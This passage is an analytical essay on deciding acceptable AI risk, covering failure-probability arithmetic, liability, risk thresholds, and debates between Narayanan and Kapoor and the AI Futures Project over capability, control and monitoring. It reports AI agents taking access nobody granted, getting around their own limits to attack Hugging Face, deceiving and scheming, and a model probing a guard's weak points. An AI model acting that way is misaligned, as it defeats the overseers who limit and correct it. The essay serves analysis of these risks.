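Somebody still has to decide what to do in the meantime, and who bears the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. A criminal court acquits if the prosecution can't prove guilt, because most people think it worse to punish the innocent than to free the guilty. A drug regulator, by contrast, rejects a drug if the company can't show that it is safe enough, because a bad drug may injure thousands of people. Either decision may be wrong, since the defendant may be guilty and the drug may be harmless.

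### How small must the risk be?

Let B be the benefit of using a system if all goes well, L the loss if it fails, and p the probability of failure. If leaving the system alone brings neither gain nor loss, using it is worthwhile on average only when:

(1 − p) × B > p × L, which means p < B / (B + L)

With B = 1 and L = 999, p must be below 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 clean, representative trials to support that figure. The number of trials grows in proportion to B + L:

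| Loss if it fails (benefit = 1) | Highest worthwhile failure probability | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 999 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 999,999 | 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 999,999,999 | 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a company gains 1 from releasing a model and is worth 9, so it can't lose more than 9 however much harm the model does. The highest risk the company would accept is 1 in 10, even if the loss to everyone else would be 999. An honest company that calculated correctly could therefore release a model that was a hundred times too risky for society.

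Making companies pay for the harm they cause narrows this gap. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), notes on a webinar Russell gave that January, reports that he favours strict liability. Liable companies need insurance, and insurers then demand safety measures. Russell pointed out that insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies products, when early domestic electricity caused fires and electrocutions. But no company or insurer could pay for a severe pandemic, so liability works best for losses that a company can survive.

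An irreversible loss changes the calculation further. Suppose each use of a system has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a loss of 999 and otherwise brings a benefit of 1. Over 10,000 uses, people can expect five failures, with total losses of 4,995 and benefits of 9,995, for a net gain of 5,000. But if a single failure would end everything, they have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through all 10,000 uses. L then has to include every later benefit that the failure would prevent, which makes it far larger than 999.

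Some people would call the loss of humanity infinite. The limit on p would then be zero, which would rule out any action with any chance of causing extinction. It might rule out inaction too, since a world without advanced AI could be destroyed by a pandemic or an asteroid that AI would have helped it survive. To get any guidance from the rule, people have to choose a level of risk they will accept.

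### What risk would be acceptable?

Russell gave evidence in December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", comparing it with the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. In the January webinar, he suggested different limits for different harms. For example, he said that an AI that impersonated a human once a month might be acceptable.

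With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million annual chance of extinction amounts to about 80 expected deaths a year. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, so Russell's limit is very strict if we count only people alive today. It is easier to defend if we also count the generations that would never exist.

No safety record could show that AI met this limit, since by the rule of three that would take 300 million years without an extinction. The evidence would have to come from understanding the system. Russell argued that nothing other experts say gives any reason to think the risk is anywhere near as low as the limit. He does not claim to know how far above the limit today's risk is, and he told the lawyers he could not say where those experts' estimates came from.

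Regulators of other technologies have set limits too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites British nuclear regulators, who consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Regulators very rarely set limits in words alone, such as "only proceed if risk is deemed low". Anthropic's verdict of "low" on Claude Opus 5.5 would therefore be unusual in those industries.

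Koessler and her colleagues would like AI companies to have numerical limits on risk, but not to follow them mechanically, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies use acceptable levels of risk to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards, then base most decisions on those capabilities, which are easier to measure. They think regulators have the best claim to set the acceptable level.

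### When nobody can calculate the risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate p for an AI catastrophe. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that there are no similar past events to count, as there are for car accidents, and no precise model, as there is for poker. That leaves personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

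They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it with asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. But they think further observation is unlikely to remove much of the uncertainty about nuclear war.

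*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It objects that the risk of nuclear war is also uncertain, since skilled forecasters have disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in one. It adds that in early 2020 some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions. The group accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming that if you are uncertain enough, you should "act as if you're certain that it's safe". That assumption is as invalid as its reverse, inferring danger from a lack of proof.

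For a single decision, a 2 per cent chance matters equally whether it comes from poor measurements or from the unpredictability of events. But better measurements may remove the first kind of doubt, which is a reason to take them before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument about the estimates themselves. The decision rule sets how low p must be but does not give the value of p. If nobody can find that value, whoever bears the burden of proof will lose, which is why the burden matters so much in this dispute.

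### What the strong reading also needs

Arguing that frontier AI is likely to cause serious harm, and not just that nobody has shown otherwise, requires four further premises. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 66 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 6 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it would be 1 in 10,000, which makes a catastrophe unlikely but is still far above any limit Russell would accept.

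**The AI is capable enough.** The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself in the next 2 to 10 years, and eventually to far surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that chess is a poor guide to how far AI can surpass people, since few real tasks leave so much room above human performance. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level, and compares assuming that it does to assuming that the fastest runner has reached the speed of light. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, says both predictions are likely to fail.

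**It has enough access to do great harm.** Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never get a more responsible job. The AI Futures Project answers that the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. Its example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. xAI took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it questions. Doctors also use ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. Agents can even take access that nobody gave them, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

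**Its errors are systematic or goal-directed.** If ten copies of a model each make a certain mistake independently once in 1,000 uses, the chance that all ten make it at once is 1 in 10^30, but it rises to 1 in 1,000 if a shared fault causes the mistake in every copy. A system that pursues a harmful goal is worse still, because it looks for opportunities. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have such goals, and Russell thinks that imitating people could produce them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rates recent incidents as level 2 on a scale of warning signs from 0 to 4, citing deception, scheming and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

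Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two authors claim no expertise in AI, says there is little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted "of their own volition". It adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Hundreds of the agents worked towards the same end and found ways past obstacles, which made their errors more dangerous than random ones, whether or not they had a will of their own.

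**People fail to correct it.** Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by an AI as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, because developers can detect it by examining a model's insides and using other AIs. The AI Futures Project thinks outside controls are suited to AIs close to the human level but would not contain a much more capable one. It compares relying on them to using a good password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies have good computer security, but they also make sure their employees aren't working for the enemy.

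The dispute over correction depends heavily on the one over capability. The AI Futures Project accepts that ordinary controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. It also considers control a valuable way to gain time even if AI becomes more capable than that.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier raised a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter. They argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how people will use it. For example, a fraudulent email may say only that a deadline is near and that the reader should click a link. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse ordinary office emails too, so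 email filters and lists of dangerous websites are a better defence.

The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse and says the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents. But safety engineers have long made a similar point about accidents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies one of their methods to AI. The method is to treat people, organisations and machines together as a structure of controls and look for ways control can fail. At OpenAI, the structure included the network restrictions, the alerts and the staff who advised that there was no need to stop ExploitGym, all of which an inspector who studied only the model's weights would have missed.

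If safety belongs to the whole system, a developer can improve it without understanding the model, for example by limiting what the model may do. Under the principle of "least privilege", an assistant gets only the access it needs for its task, so one that drafts emails cannot send them or delete files. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend making actions reversible and adding circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. These measures reduce L in the decision rule. If L falls from 999 to 9, the developer needs about 30 clean trials instead of 3,000.

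Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a kind of guard that reduces p. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden action no more than once in 1,000 uses, and a separate guard misses no more than one such attempt in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the action gets through at most once in a million uses. About 3,000 tests of the model and 3,000 of the guard, all without a failure, would support this, whereas testing the two as a single black box would take three million.

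The calculation assumes that the guard can recognise the forbidden action, which is easy for a payment above £100 but hard for bad advice. The calculation also assumes that the model's attempts are not aimed at the guard's weak points. If the model searches for the one attempt in 1,000 that the guard misses, the guard may provide little protection. The third premise, about goal-directed errors, therefore matters even to people who rely on guards.

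### Agents that change their surroundings

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The case for measures in the model is stronger for agents with wide access. An agent that manages someone's email, files and bank account is valuable because it can act in many places without asking, and every permission its owner removes makes it less useful. An owner who leaves those permissions in place must rely more on how the model itself behaves.

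Janků and colleagues would base safety standards on a model's abilities. They think that a drone bought for family photographs should get the same scrutiny as a military one if it can carry a heavy load. This goes too far if the owner can reliably limit what the drone carries. But a capable agent may get around its own limits, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. A model's safety depends on its surroundings, which the model's actions can change.

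Narayanan and Kapoor changed some of their views after the attack. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, they admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking. In 2025, they had expected market forces to do much to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. They now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, and liability for what the companies' agents do.

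They still think extra money is better spent on control, meaning safeguards outside the model, than on alignment. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents will require further research. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up. This brings them closer to the AI Futures Project than they were in 2025, though the two still disagree about how capable AI will become and whether control could contain it.

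Their admission about development also affects what developers should have to prove, and when. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) criticizes many proposed rules for ignoring the practical realities of creating powerful AI safely. Certifying an airliner before release protects its passengers, but one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it.

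### Can people learn from the mistakes?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the incidents of 2026 support their view that AI risks develop gradually. The agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. If minor failures usually come before major ones of the same kind, developers have time to learn.

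The evidence is encouraging but mixed. OpenAI did not find out that its agents were responsible until after the victim had announced the attack, and its later model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. Byrnes's worry about an AI's first real chance to take power would also remain, because a model might behave well in every situation where less was at stake.

Even good equations can leave something out. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the 1954 American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Physicists could correct the mistake before their next test, but nobody would have had that chance after a similar mistake about whether a bomb would ignite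 the atmosphere.

Suppose developers will find ten serious faults, each only when it first causes a failure, and each failure has a 1 per cent chance of being irreversible. They have about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding an irreversible failure. For flattery or bad spreadsheet advice, 1 per cent is a large overestimate, and learning from mistakes is the right approach. For faults that could help someone release a pathogen, nobody knows how likely a failure is to be irreversible, and a 10 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster would be far too high.

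### The cost of waiting

The decision rule has so far ignored the benefits lost by not using a system, such as the cancers it would have found or the security holes it would have fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Google has used language models to help find flaws in open-source software. They add that a model trained to refuse such work would be useless to defenders, while determined attackers could train their own model.

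Let C be the cost of a delay, and suppose that the delay reduces the probability of failure from p to p′. Waiting is worthwhile if:

(p − p′) × (B + L) > C

With B = 1, L = 999 and a delay that loses a tenth of the benefit, waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of failure by more than 1 in 10,000. If L is 9, the reduction has to be more than 1 in 100. It therefore makes sense to wait much longer before releasing a model that might help make biological weapons than one that summarises meetings. However, a company that waits may achieve little if its competitors release equally dangerous models.

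Society can also use the time to reduce L. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this approach, which they call resilience, to restricting who can have powerful AI. Resilience spreads defences across society instead of relying on a single chokepoint. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences whichever model a customer has used. But these defences reduce L only if they are built, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience.

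A delay that changes neither p nor L only adds to the harm from waiting. This supports Russell's preference for a barrier that developers can pass by demonstrating safety, rather than a general slowdown, as long as safety can be demonstrated. If it can't, the barrier becomes a ban, and the harm from waiting grows each year.
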